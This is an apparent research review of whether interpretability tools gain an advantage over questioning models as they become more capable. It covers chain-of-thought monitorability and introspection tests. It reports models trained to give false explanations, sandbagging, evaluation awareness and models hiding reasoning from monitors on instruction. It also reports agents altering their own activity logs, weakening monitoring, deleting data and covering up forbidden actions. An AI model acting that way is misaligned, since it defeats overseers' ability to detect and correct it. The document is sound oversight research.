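The lower limit is zero because an ideal investigator can ignore the tool. For the upper limit, suppose she assigns probability *p* to the answer "yes". She predicts whichever answer is more likely, so her expected accuracy is one half plus the average distance between *p* and one half. The tool can raise her expected accuracy by at most the average amount it moves *p*. Pinsker's inequality limits that average to the square root of half the information.

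If the tool provides 0.005 nats, which is less than 1 per cent of the information in a coin toss, the limit is √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. So even a tool that reveals very little could in principle make a noticeable difference. The formula is most useful when the tool adds no information. If the explanation already reveals the rule that the model follows, no tool can improve on it.

The limit applies only to ideal investigators. A real investigator might gain more, because a tool could point her to something she overlooked in the examples.

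Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each copy learned to answer a yes-or-no question about cases described by ten fields. The question was whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violated a policy, depending on the copy. The answer followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the fields. For example, the answer might be yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70.

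A third of the copies also learned to give the true reason for their answer. Another third learned to give a false reason, based on fields that did not affect the decision. The rest learned to answer without explaining. In all three groups, the yes-or-no answers followed the true rule.

Each investigator was a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 received ten cases with the target's decisions and wrote a hypothesis about the rule, which GPT-4.1 then applied to 90 further cases. Some investigators also received one extra input, either the output of a white-box tool or an explanation obtained by prefilling the target's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because".

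| Accuracy on new cases (%) | Faithful explanations | No explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Examples and prefilling | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Examples and relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Examples and plain gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Examples and logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Examples and SAE features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
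| Examples and circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |
| Tree voting on the examples | 76.3 | 77.1 | 78.5 |

The 90 per cent confidence intervals are about 2 points either side of each figure.

When the explanations were faithful, prefilling did best, at 81.8 per cent. Relevance patching, a gradient method, was the best white-box tool, at 79.4 per cent. When the explanations were misleading, prefilling fell to 73.1 per cent, below the 75.0 per cent the investigator got from the examples alone, while relevance patching stayed at 78.7 per cent. The advantage of reading over asking therefore went from −2.4 points to +5.6, mostly because asking got worse.

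Training the models to explain themselves falsely made asking less useful but left relevance patching about as useful as before, which supports part of the case for a growing advantage. But the training gave the models no reason to disguise how they reached their decisions. Their decisions also remained truthful, so the investigator could check a false explanation against ten real examples, which may be why misleading explanations did so little damage. False explanations would be harder to detect in a model that also behaved differently under investigation.

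Tree voting, a simple program described by Zhong and colleagues, reads nothing inside the model. It generates 200,000 possible decision trees, discards those that conflict with the ten examples and lets the rest vote on each new case. On the models with misleading explanations it scored 78.5 per cent, almost the same as relevance patching. So the examples contained more information than GPT-5.1 had extracted from them, and relevance patching may have helped partly by making up for the investigator's weakness. Tree voting had an unfair advantage, because it assumed from the start that the rule was a decision tree. Relevance patching still beat it by about 3 points on the other two groups of models.

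### Why gradients helped

To find out what each tool was measuring, Zhong and colleagues calculated an importance score for each field in the car-buying cases and looked at why the scores varied. With relevance patching, about 56 per cent of the variation came from whether the field was part of the hidden rule, and about 3 per cent came from which field it was. With the logit lens, 2 per cent came from whether the field was part of the rule, and 47 per cent came from which field it was.

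The gradient methods trace the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" back to the words in the input. If the car's brand doesn't affect the decision, changing it should hardly change this difference, so these methods give the brand a low score. The logit lens and SAEs pick up whatever the model represents, and a model that reads "black BMW" will probably represent both the colour and the brand, whether or not it uses them to decide.

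But using gradients didn't always make a tool useful. The SAE method in the table also used them to pick out features, and its scores contained almost no information about the rule. Its SAEs were ready-made ones for Gemma and hadn't been adapted to the 720 fine-tuned copies. Circuit tracing, which builds attribution graphs, produced so much output that the researchers had to filter it and cut it to about 200,000 tokens. Zhong and colleagues suggest that presenting this output better might make circuit tracing more useful.

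Even with relevance patching, the investigator often learned which fields mattered without learning the exact thresholds, such as a risk score of 70. On the models without explanations, relevance patching raised accuracy by 4.7 points over the examples alone, but raised a score for naming the right fields by 16.8 points, from 61.6 to 78.4.

### What Pando leaves open

No investigator in the table got both an explanation and a white-box tool. The results therefore show how reading compares with asking, and how much each adds to ten examples, but not how much reading helps someone who has already asked.

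In a later experiment, Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend about 25 hours improving an investigator that combined prefilling with gradients. The improved version scored 79.5 per cent on the models with misleading explanations, slightly above relevance patching alone, so the false explanations don't seem to have hurt it much. It also had other improvements, such as better prompts, so this result doesn't cleanly measure uplift either. The researchers tested it on models with misleading explanations or none, but not on models with faithful ones, where an investigator needs a tool least.

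Pando also can't show a trend with capability, because all 720 targets are copies of one small model, and the researchers chose which copies would explain themselves truthfully. Whether the advantage grows depends partly on how truthfully larger models explain themselves when researchers haven't controlled this, and on whether the tools work as well on those models. In terms of the invented example, Pando shows the effect of changing *h*, but not how *h* changes with capability.

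The experiment varied the difficulty of the task, and whether the advantage grew with difficulty depended on the score. On the models without explanations, relevance patching predicted decisions more accurately than the examples alone, by 2.2 points for rules with one field, about 6.5 points for two or three fields and 3.6 points for four. Its lead in naming the right fields was 6.1 points for one field and 22.7 for four. With four fields, all the investigators predicted decisions poorly, which left little room for a large lead in accuracy, although some had learned much more about the rule than others.

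With only three examples, relevance patching led by about 10 points on models with misleading explanations or none. Its lead shrank as the investigators saw more examples.

### Comparing models of different capability

A study of capability should give every model the same tasks, and those tasks should cover a range of difficulty. If they are so easy that asking already gets 98 per cent right on the strongest model, reading can add at most 2 percentage points. If they are all hard for the strongest model, both methods may fail on the weakest one.

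The models must also be questioned equally well. In the experiment by Villuri and colleagues, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, so it was right half the time. A probe on its activations was right 90 per cent of the time. Most of this 40-point gap came from poor questioning. With four worked examples in the prompt, the model's own accuracy rose to 81 per cent.

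The largest model had a different problem because 113 of its free replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". As a result, accuracy on free answers fell from 93 per cent in the version with 4 billion weights to 85 per cent in the version with 8 billion. When the researchers compared only the scores each model gave to those two words, accuracy rose from 92 to 94 per cent. The probe was equally good at telling valid from invalid conclusions in both models, so reading's advantage over asking grew when the models answered freely but shrank when they had to choose between the two words.

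Villuri and colleagues also compared the probe with how strongly each model favoured "yes" over "no". On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe's lead fell from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest. This suggests a shrinking advantage on one kind of logic problem, among small models that had no reason to hide their answers. Part of the fall may be because both scores were at least 0.98 in the largest model, which left little room for a lead.

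Asking and reading also need equal budgets, though it isn't obvious what counts as equal. Pando gave every investigator the same number of examples. Other studies might equalise compute or the researchers' time, and a larger model takes more compute both to question and to read. Relevance patching's lead shrank as the number of examples increased, so a result at a single budget could be misleading, and it would be better to report results across a range of budgets.

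Tools need equally good tuning for each model. The best layer for a probe may differ from one model to the next, and an SAE made for one model may not suit another. Researchers could spend the same effort on each model, or keep improving each tool until it stops getting better. Equal effort shows which method is more practical. Tuning until nothing improves gives a better idea of what the activations contain, but it could hide how much more work larger models take to read.

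Studies that use model organisms also have to keep the training method constant. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as believing false facts about baking cakes or favouring Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The success of activation oracles and lenses still varied greatly with the training method. Quirks mixed into a model's normal training were often harder to read than quirks added afterwards. If a small model organism and a large one were trained differently, a difference in how readable they are might come from the training rather than their size.

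The advantage of reading internals can vary a lot even among ordinary models of similar size. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how well three models ranked correct answers to factual questions above incorrect ones, comparing a probe on the activations with the best score they could get from the model's output probabilities. The probe did 57 per cent better for a Gemma model with 9 billion weights, but only 14 per cent better for a Llama model with 8 billion. If researchers compared a small Llama with a large Gemma, the advantage could therefore seem to grow with capability when the difference really came from the model family. They would need to test several sizes within each of at least two families.

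## Do more capable models put less of their thinking into words?

Pando controlled how truthfully models explained their decisions when asked. But an investigator can read a model's chain of thought without asking it anything, and that is also black-box evidence.

Writing a chain of thought lets a model carry out longer calculations. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so a model with 60 layers can do at most 60 layers' worth of work in sequence before it has to produce a token. For a longer calculation, the model can write down an intermediate result, which then enters at the first layer, and build on it. Someone who reads the chain of thought therefore sees part of the calculation itself, while an answer to a follow-up question comes after the calculation and doesn't affect it.

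The two sources can therefore change independently. If a new model can fit a calculation into one pass through its layers, it has less need to write down the steps, but it may still describe them correctly when asked. Another model might write out every calculation and lie about its motives. In the invented example, *k* and *h* described answers to questions, so a shorter chain of thought doesn't by itself lower either.

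Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for monitoring a model's written reasoning. The model must need to write out its reasoning for complex tasks, the text must be readable, it must reflect the actual computation, a monitor must be able to catch harmful behaviour in it, and it must add something to what the model's actions already reveal. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed). A chain of thought could score well on both and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

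### Solving problems without writing

Researchers can test how much a model needs its chain of thought by taking it away. In one test reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing any working. It rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to an account of the results by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Models tested earlier had reached 6 minutes at most.

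OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevents it from reasoning in writing. A model might respond to this restriction by moving its working into the final answer or into the instructions it sends to a tool, where a monitor could still read it, so OpenAI included tasks that leave no room for this, such as questions that require an immediate number. Lindsey cites a similar finding in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into its chain of thought.

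These tests measure what models can do when they can't write, so they don't show how much reasoning models leave out when writing is allowed. A model may still write out steps it could have done silently. The minutes also measure how hard a problem is for a person, which gives little indication of how long the model's own reasoning would have been.

Whether more capable models put less into words also depends on which tasks a researcher compares. On problems of fixed difficulty, more capable models clearly need to write less. A 30-minute problem, for example, was beyond silent reasoning before Astra and no longer is. But more capable models also take on harder tasks, and for the hardest ones they can manage, they may need to write as much as ever. This gives an investigator some reassurance about long, complicated plots, but not about a short lie or a deliberate mistake in a test, which may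 need very little reasoning.

### What a monitor can still find

OpenAI also measured how often three kinds of monitor caught Astra's misbehaviour in tests. Every monitor was given the model's inputs. One was also given the chain of thought, another the actions and outputs, and the third all of these. If the chain-of-thought monitor gets worse while the monitor of actions and outputs does not, the written reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than before.

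The system card reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", meaning that Astra's chain of thought contained incriminating information less often when the model misbehaved. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the finding that the monitor with full access also did significantly worse on Astra than on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths. Shorter replies alone are therefore unlikely to explain the decline. Both OpenAI and AISI also found that recent models were better at evading monitors when testers told them to try.

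Losing the chain of thought matters more for some kinds of misbehaviour than for others. OpenAI found that a monitor could flag many highly destructive actions without any chain of thought. Sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose, is much harder to detect this way. A model that fails a test of dangerous capabilities may be unable to do the task or may be holding back. Its actions can look the same in both cases, and reading its chain of thought was a way to tell them apart.

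Davies and Bearman call the gain from reading the chain of thought as well as the actions "uplift", the word researchers also use for the gain from a white-box tool. If models write down less of their reasoning, this uplift shrinks, until an investigator who can read the chain of thought has little advantage over one who can't.

### Control over the chain of thought

A model could also write at length and leave out the part that matters. Researchers at OpenAI and several universities built a benchmark called CoT-Control to test how well models can do this. In each of its more than 13,000 tasks, a model must solve a problem while following an instruction about its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. The score is the share of cases in which the chain of thought follows the instruction. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that 13 models from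 several developers scored between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent.

Newer models have scored much higher. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9 per cent, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Some older models had scored above GPT-5.5 Thinking, and most of the rise came in a single release, so scores don't seem to increase steadily with capability.

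AISI found a similar tendency when it told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had trouble keeping it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. As 凤凰网 notes, the finding applies to explicitly instructed models, and AISI gave no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

A chain of thought was useful evidence partly because models seemed unable to edit it much. If a model can control what it includes, an investigator has to ask whether it is being candid, as she does with self-reports. OpenAI considers high control undesirable for this reason. It has also found that telling Astra about a monitor can make the model write much less, so the choice of what to include depends at least partly on who the model expects to read it.

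### Is capability the cause?

The argument for a growing advantage holds only if capability itself causes these changes, so that they continue as models improve. If a particular training method causes them, developers could stop using that method.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) links the ability to reason without writing to improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. This favours capability as the reason models put less of their thinking into words. Developers don't want to make pretraining worse, and a model that predicts text better will presumably need fewer written steps for a given problem.

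Control over the chain of thought seems to have developed differently. OpenAI found that in Astra, unlike in earlier models, it increased especially during reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and whatever earns a high score is reinforced. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* had warned in 2025 that this stage could damage written reasoning. Most obviously, developers might reward models for reasoning that looked good. The paper also described an indirect route: the same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training a model to give polished answers might make its reasoning more polished too. Developers could also unintentionally favour models whose reasoning reveals less if, over many training runs, they used the chain of thought to find and fix flaws in their training tasks.

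OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's chain of thought was not directly graded to any significant extent during training, but training could still have affected it indirectly. OpenAI also found that models' control over their chain of thought was correlated with their ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning. If one causes the other, both may keep rising with capability. A correlation across a few models can't show whether it does, because newer models differ from older ones in many other ways. OpenAI is investigating whether it can reverse the increase in control in future training runs.

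A change in architecture could have the same effect as greater capability. A looped model runs the same layers several times before it produces each token, so it can do more work in sequence without writing anything. Davies and Bearman mention press reports that Astra has such a design, which OpenAI had not categorically confirmed. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for the increase in control, but that statement doesn't cover the increase in unwritten problem-solving.

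*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of looping more directly, by varying how many times two looped Ouro models went through their layers on eight tasks. This kept the weights fixed, which a comparison between generations can't do. Going from four loops to eight changed how well a monitor could read the models, but across 32 comparisons these changes were not significantly correlated with changes in the length of the chain of thought (r = 0.248). With so few comparisons, a modest relationship could easily go undetected. Still, the result suggests that counting tokens is a poor way to track monitorability, because a chain of thought can become more or less informative while staying the same length.

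### Evidence that written reasoning still works

Results from earlier models were more reassuring. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the OpenAI paper that also tried follow-up questions, tracked o3 and GPT-5.1 during training and found no material decline in monitorability on average. On some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, such as science questions with a hint that gave away the answer, the chain of thought became shorter and monitorability fell. Those tasks now look like an early sign, since models have come to need less written reasoning for many more tasks. But the average shows that monitorability can persist through a large amount of reinforcement learning.

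Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, but that its chain of thought remained "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation" (quoted in Davies and Bearman). OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs inside ordinary text about something else. Astra therefore still has to reason where a monitor can see it when a task is too long to do silently, and OpenAI concludes that the danger may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI's agents have also tried to alter their own activity logs and weaken the monitoring of internal workloads. According to 凤凰网, their reasoning remained transparent when they did, and the independent evaluator METR found no evidence that agents had successfully tampered with it.

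Models have begun to write more often about whether they are being evaluated. In a simulation based on OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra's chain of thought showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found it in 41.1 per cent of its Astra samples and 27.7 per cent of its GPT-5.5 samples at the same reasoning setting. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs.

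These counts can't show whether models now put a larger share of their suspicions into words. Suppose one model suspects it is being tested in 10 per cent of runs and always writes this down, while its successor suspects it in 60 per cent of runs and writes it down a third of the time. A reader would find written suspicions rising from 10 to 20 per cent of runs and might conclude that the newer model is more open. Distinguishing greater openness from more frequent suspicion requires a method that also detects unwritten suspicions, as NLAs did with Claude Opus 4.6.

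The evidence that Astra behaves better has a similar problem. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If Astra is harder to monitor, some of the drop could come from missed cases. Missed cases probably don't explain the whole drop, because this category includes deleting data and disabling monitoring systems, which a monitor can recognise from the model's actions. The drop was about 57 per cent when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model wrote that it might be in a test.

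AISI still finds monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to conceal or that takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. In May 2026 it had published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report on how oversight might weaken, drawing on 25 interviews with experts. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI's technical report on the later tests, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

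### Why Anthropic gave priority to reading activations

Anthropic's interpretability team has acted on the same concern. For most of its history, the team tried to explain models completely by splitting them into parts that people could understand and describing how the parts worked together. In a December 2026 update, Lindsey announced that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

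The concern that outputs and written reasoning will reveal less is the only part of the case for this change that rests on growing capability. Lindsey cites both Mythos 5.2 and Astra as evidence for this concern.

Another reason is that Claude and other models have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic wants to know what led to those decisions and explain it to the public. Investigators would need to do this even if models stopped improving. Lindsey also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment, which is a question about Anthropic's methods as much as about capability.

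Researchers have also favored translating activations into text because it has proved more practical than giving a complete account of a model's mechanisms, which has been difficult. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on these translation tools. Paying to use the tools on working systems is a stronger endorsement than publishing a paper about them. But a company can find a monitor worth running as an extra check without knowing that it beats a well-designed monitor that reads the model's text.

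Lindsey does not consider these monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Because serious misbehaviour is rare, most of a monitor's alarms will be false unless its false alarm rate is very low. Suppose misbehaviour happens in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and a monitor catches every case but also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless tasks. In 100,000 tasks it will correctly flag 100 and wrongly flag 999, so about nine in ten alarms are false. Someone then has to check them. The monitor would be most useful when the model wrote nothing down, but its description of an activation is also hardest to check then, because no text supports it.

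### Does unwritten reasoning make reading more valuable?

When a model writes down less of its reasoning, reading its activations can reveal more that the text leaves out, but only if the tools can find it. Suppose a text monitor catches 80 of 100 cases of misbehaviour in an older model and 50 of 100 in a newer one, so the number it misses rises from 20 to 50. If a tool that reads activations finds half of the missed cases in each model, it adds 10 cases in the older model and 25 in the newer one. If it finds half of them in the older model but only a tenth in the newer one, the number it adds falls from 10 to 5.

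There is some reason to expect tools for reading a model's internals to work, because a model that solves a problem without writing out its steps still has to compute the intermediate results in its activations. A short reply also leaves fewer activations to search.

But the steps a model doesn't write down may be hard to recover. Written reasoning spreads a calculation over many tokens and puts each intermediate result into ordinary words. Silent reasoning can pack several steps into a few token positions, and a tool that reads a single layer may miss a result that the model computes and uses in other layers. In the blackmail test, the NLA's output sometimes omitted a suspicion even beside the words in which Claude had expressed it, so it may also miss suspicions that Claude never writes down.

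Maths problems would be a good test of this. Researchers could choose problems that a model solves without writing out its steps, work out which intermediate results it is likely to need, and see whether a tool finds them in the activations. They would have to check that the tool wasn't solving the problem itself, which a verbalizer built from a capable model might well do. If they changed an intermediate result inside the model and the final answer changed to match, that would be stronger evidence that the tool had found a step the model used.

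AISI says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. OpenAI is studying activation monitoring as an alternative, along with training that would encourage models to keep their reasoning readable without teaching them to hide things. If that training worked, the chain of thought could recover some of its value even as capability rose, and reading activations would add less to what it shows.

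## Do more capable models report their own states better?

An investigator who finds nothing useful in a model's chain of thought can still ask the model about itself. The argument that reading internals loses its advantage over asking as models improve depends on their answers getting better. In the invented example, *k*, the probability that a model can state the correct answer, would have to rise.

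Measuring *k* is difficult because researchers usually don't know what state a model is in. They also can't judge a model's description of its state by how convincing it sounds, because training text is full of people describing their thoughts and a model can imitate them. Researchers mostly use two tests to address this. In concept injection, they add a known pattern to the model's activations and ask whether it notices anything. In self-prediction, they ask a model how it would respond to a prompt, run the prompt to check, and test whether another model trained on the same examples predicts the response equally well.

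### Concept injection

Jack Lindsey introduced concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic published in October 2025. Suppose the concept is bread. Lindsey records the activation at one layer when the model reads "Tell me about bread", then subtracts the average activation for the same request about a hundred other words. This leaves a list of numbers, *v*, that mostly represents bread. In a new conversation, he adds it to the activations at the same layer:

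*h* → *h* + *αv*

Here *α* sets the strength of the injection. Lindsey tells the model that he can inject thoughts into its mind and will do so in half the trials, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about. An answer counts as a success only if the model reports noticing something before it mentions bread, and then correctly names bread. The order matters because adding *v* makes the model more likely to write "bread" anyway, and a model that wrote the word first might have noticed it only by reading its own reply.

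Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. None of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. To check whether injections simply made the model say yes more often, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase.

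Twenty per cent is a low score for a test that gives the model so much help. Lindsey told the model what to look for and reported the result from the layer and injection strength that worked best. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested it had detected the injection. However, training never includes injected patterns, so models may be better at reporting states that arise naturally.

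Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the most capable of the nine production models tested, did best. Among the other seven, scores did not closely follow capability. Lindsey also tested versions of the models that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests, and some of the older ones did better than their production counterparts. The models differed in many ways besides capability, so the two Opus models' lead is only weak evidence that more capable models report their own states better.

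### Noticing an injection without knowing what it was

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection in 54 per cent of its usable replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 32 per cent. Neither model claimed to detect an injection when there was none, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But Qwen named the right concept in at most 14 per cent of replies, and Llama in at most 13 per cent. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" three times out of four.

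Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words whatever the concept, whereas partial access to the concept should have produced related guesses. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began to reply, Qwen detected injections about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less, especially when the injection was at a later layer. The correct names therefore seem to come largely from the injection pushing the model towards certain words. In some of Lindsey's successes, the model may have really detected the injection but named the concept because of this push.

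An alarm without a description still helps an investigator by showing her where to look, but she would then have to read the activations to find out what set it off.

Some of the models' reports of an injection may not have come from detecting it. At one setting, Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen unrelated questions during an injection. It said yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked whether it had received an injection itself. At many other layers, though, the models were just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that they had. A check that uses only ordinary factual questions would miss this bias towards yes, because it arises mainly with questions about strange experiences.

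The models also made the opposite error. When they denied noticing an injection, a logit lens at the middle layers often showed a ratio of "yes" to "no" that was 10 to 1,000 times its normal level. By the final layers, "no" was more likely than "yes". The injection lowered the ratio on ordinary questions, so a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't explain the result. Reading the internals revealed information that was missing from the answer, although the signal appeared only after the researchers asked the question. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) also found that the signal weakened in the last layers of all three models tested.

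### How training changes the score

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the stage of training at which models learn to detect injections. After pretraining alone, Gemma3-27B reported an injected thought in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. OLMo-3.1-32B, another open model, whose developers released copies from each stage of training, still could not tell the difference after training on examples of good replies. It began to do so only after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies.

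The preference pairs used in DPO didn't have to be about introspection. When the researchers ran DPO themselves, leaving out any one subject area made little difference, and training on any single area worked to some extent. Training only on the better reply from each pair did not work. Macar and colleagues traced detection to two groups of features. One group makes "no" the default answer, and the other responds to unusual activations and switches the first group off.

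Training can also make models deny having internal states. To test this, the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma3-27B's activations. At the same injection strength, the model's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and its false alarm rate rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The share of trials in which it both detected and correctly named the concept rose from 4.6 to 24.1 per cent. The original model was capable of much better reports than it gave, so estimating *k* from its answers gives a value that is far too low.

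Refusals can distort a comparison of sizes in the same way. One researcher repeated the injection test on six Qwen2.5 models and subtracted each model's false alarm rate from its success rate. The score rose from −35 points at 0.5 billion parameters to +41 at 14 billion, then fell to −49 at 32 billion. But the largest model refused in 44 per cent of its replies, for example by saying that as an AI it has no thoughts. The scoring counted refusals as failures even when there was no injection, so a model that correctly said it noticed nothing could be marked as raising a false alarm because of its wording.

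With refusals excluded, the 32-billion-parameter model scored +20. A version trained further on code never refused and scored +58, higher than any of the six models. The largest model may therefore have been the most able to detect injections, but the coding version's training also differed. The study used only four concepts and relied on a language model to judge the replies.

Even the wording of the prompt can affect models differently. Before the test, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave some models a document with information relevant to introspection. The document improved Qwen-32B's accuracy but reduced Llama-70B's from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent. If they had tested both models only with the document, the larger one would have looked much worse than it was.

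### Introspection by model size

A test designed for large models may not work on small ones. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that injections made Llama 8B more inclined to say yes to any question. The shift was the same for a question about injected thoughts as for one about whether the Moon is made of green cheese, with a correlation of 0.999 across 40 settings. Subtracting false alarms in trials without an injection would not correct for this bias, because the injection itself causes it.

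Two other tasks replaced the yes-or-no question. In one, the model reads several numbered sentences and has to say which one has an injected concept. In the other, two sentences each have an injection, and the model has to pick the stronger injection. A general tendency to say yes can't help with either task.

Hahami and colleagues tested three Llama and three Gemma models, from about 1 to 26 billion weights. Larger models generally did better, though not on every task. On the task with five sentences, where chance is 20 per cent, Llama 1B did no better than chance, Llama 3B scored about 65 per cent and Llama 8B about 88 per cent. On the strength question with abstract concepts, the three Gemma models scored about 85, 90 and 95 per cent, from smallest to largest.

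These were each model's best scores across many layers and strengths. Averaging over all the settings gives a much weaker trend. With ten sentences, the three Llama models averaged 9.6, 14.4 and 16.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for chance. On the strength question, all three averaged below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. An investigator can't choose the layer or strength of a naturally occurring state, so a best score probably overstates how well she could rely on a model's reports.

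Finding the altered sentence is also easier than describing a thought. A model could do it by detecting unusual activations, without treating them as its own states. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues mention related evidence that models that detect injections can't reliably distinguish them from comparable changes to the input text.

The trend changed when Hahami and colleagues trained the models on the task. They showed each model ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into one, and trained the model to give that sentence's number.

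| Share of altered sentences found (%; chance is 10) | Average before training | Best before training | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6 | 15.4 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3B | 14.4 | 100.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama 8B | 16.8 | 100.0 | 28.3 |

After training, the smallest model had the highest average. This shows that a model's score before training is a poor measure of what it can learn to report, and that the order of the models can depend on how much training they have had. It doesn't mean that small models have more self-knowledge, because the training might have suited the smallest model better, or the larger ones might have needed more of it.

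### Self-prediction

Self-prediction can be tested without changing the model's activations. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) recorded how a model answered many prompts, such as a request to continue a sequence of numbers. They then trained it to predict properties of its own answers, such as whether the next number it gave would be odd or even. They asked about a property rather than the whole answer because the model could produce the whole answer just by responding to the prompt.

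Next they trained a second model on the same examples, so that both had been given the same information about the first model's behaviour. They then tested both on types of prompt that were not in the training data. If the first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, it might have some access to itself that the second lacked.

After training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent when Llama predicted it. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage didn't arise just because one model was better at predicting in general. More training examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled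 off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples.

Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude's answers, without training it further to predict itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent, so it had not merely memorised how it used to behave.

The effect of capability is harder to see. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had an advantage of only 0.8 points when predicting itself. Binder and colleagues suspect that it couldn't work out its answer and then a property of that answer without writing anything down. But GPT-4o was more capable than Llama and had a smaller advantage, about 13 points compared with 17. Each was compared with a different model, so we can't use these figures to rank the two models' self-knowledge. The experiment also tested only models that are now old.

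A model may also have an advantage in predicting its own behaviour simply because it resembles itself. Lindsey discusses work by Song and colleagues, who found that models predict each other better when they are more similar in behaviour or design, and that a model predicting itself did no better than this similarity would suggest. A model might therefore predict its behaviour well without examining any internal state. If so, an investigator could get almost the same predictions from an earlier version of the model, which might have less reason to mislead her.

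Lederman and Mahowald cite another study, in which Song and colleagues found that some smaller models fail to introspect about their knowledge of language. A model can use grammar well without being able to report what it knows about grammar.

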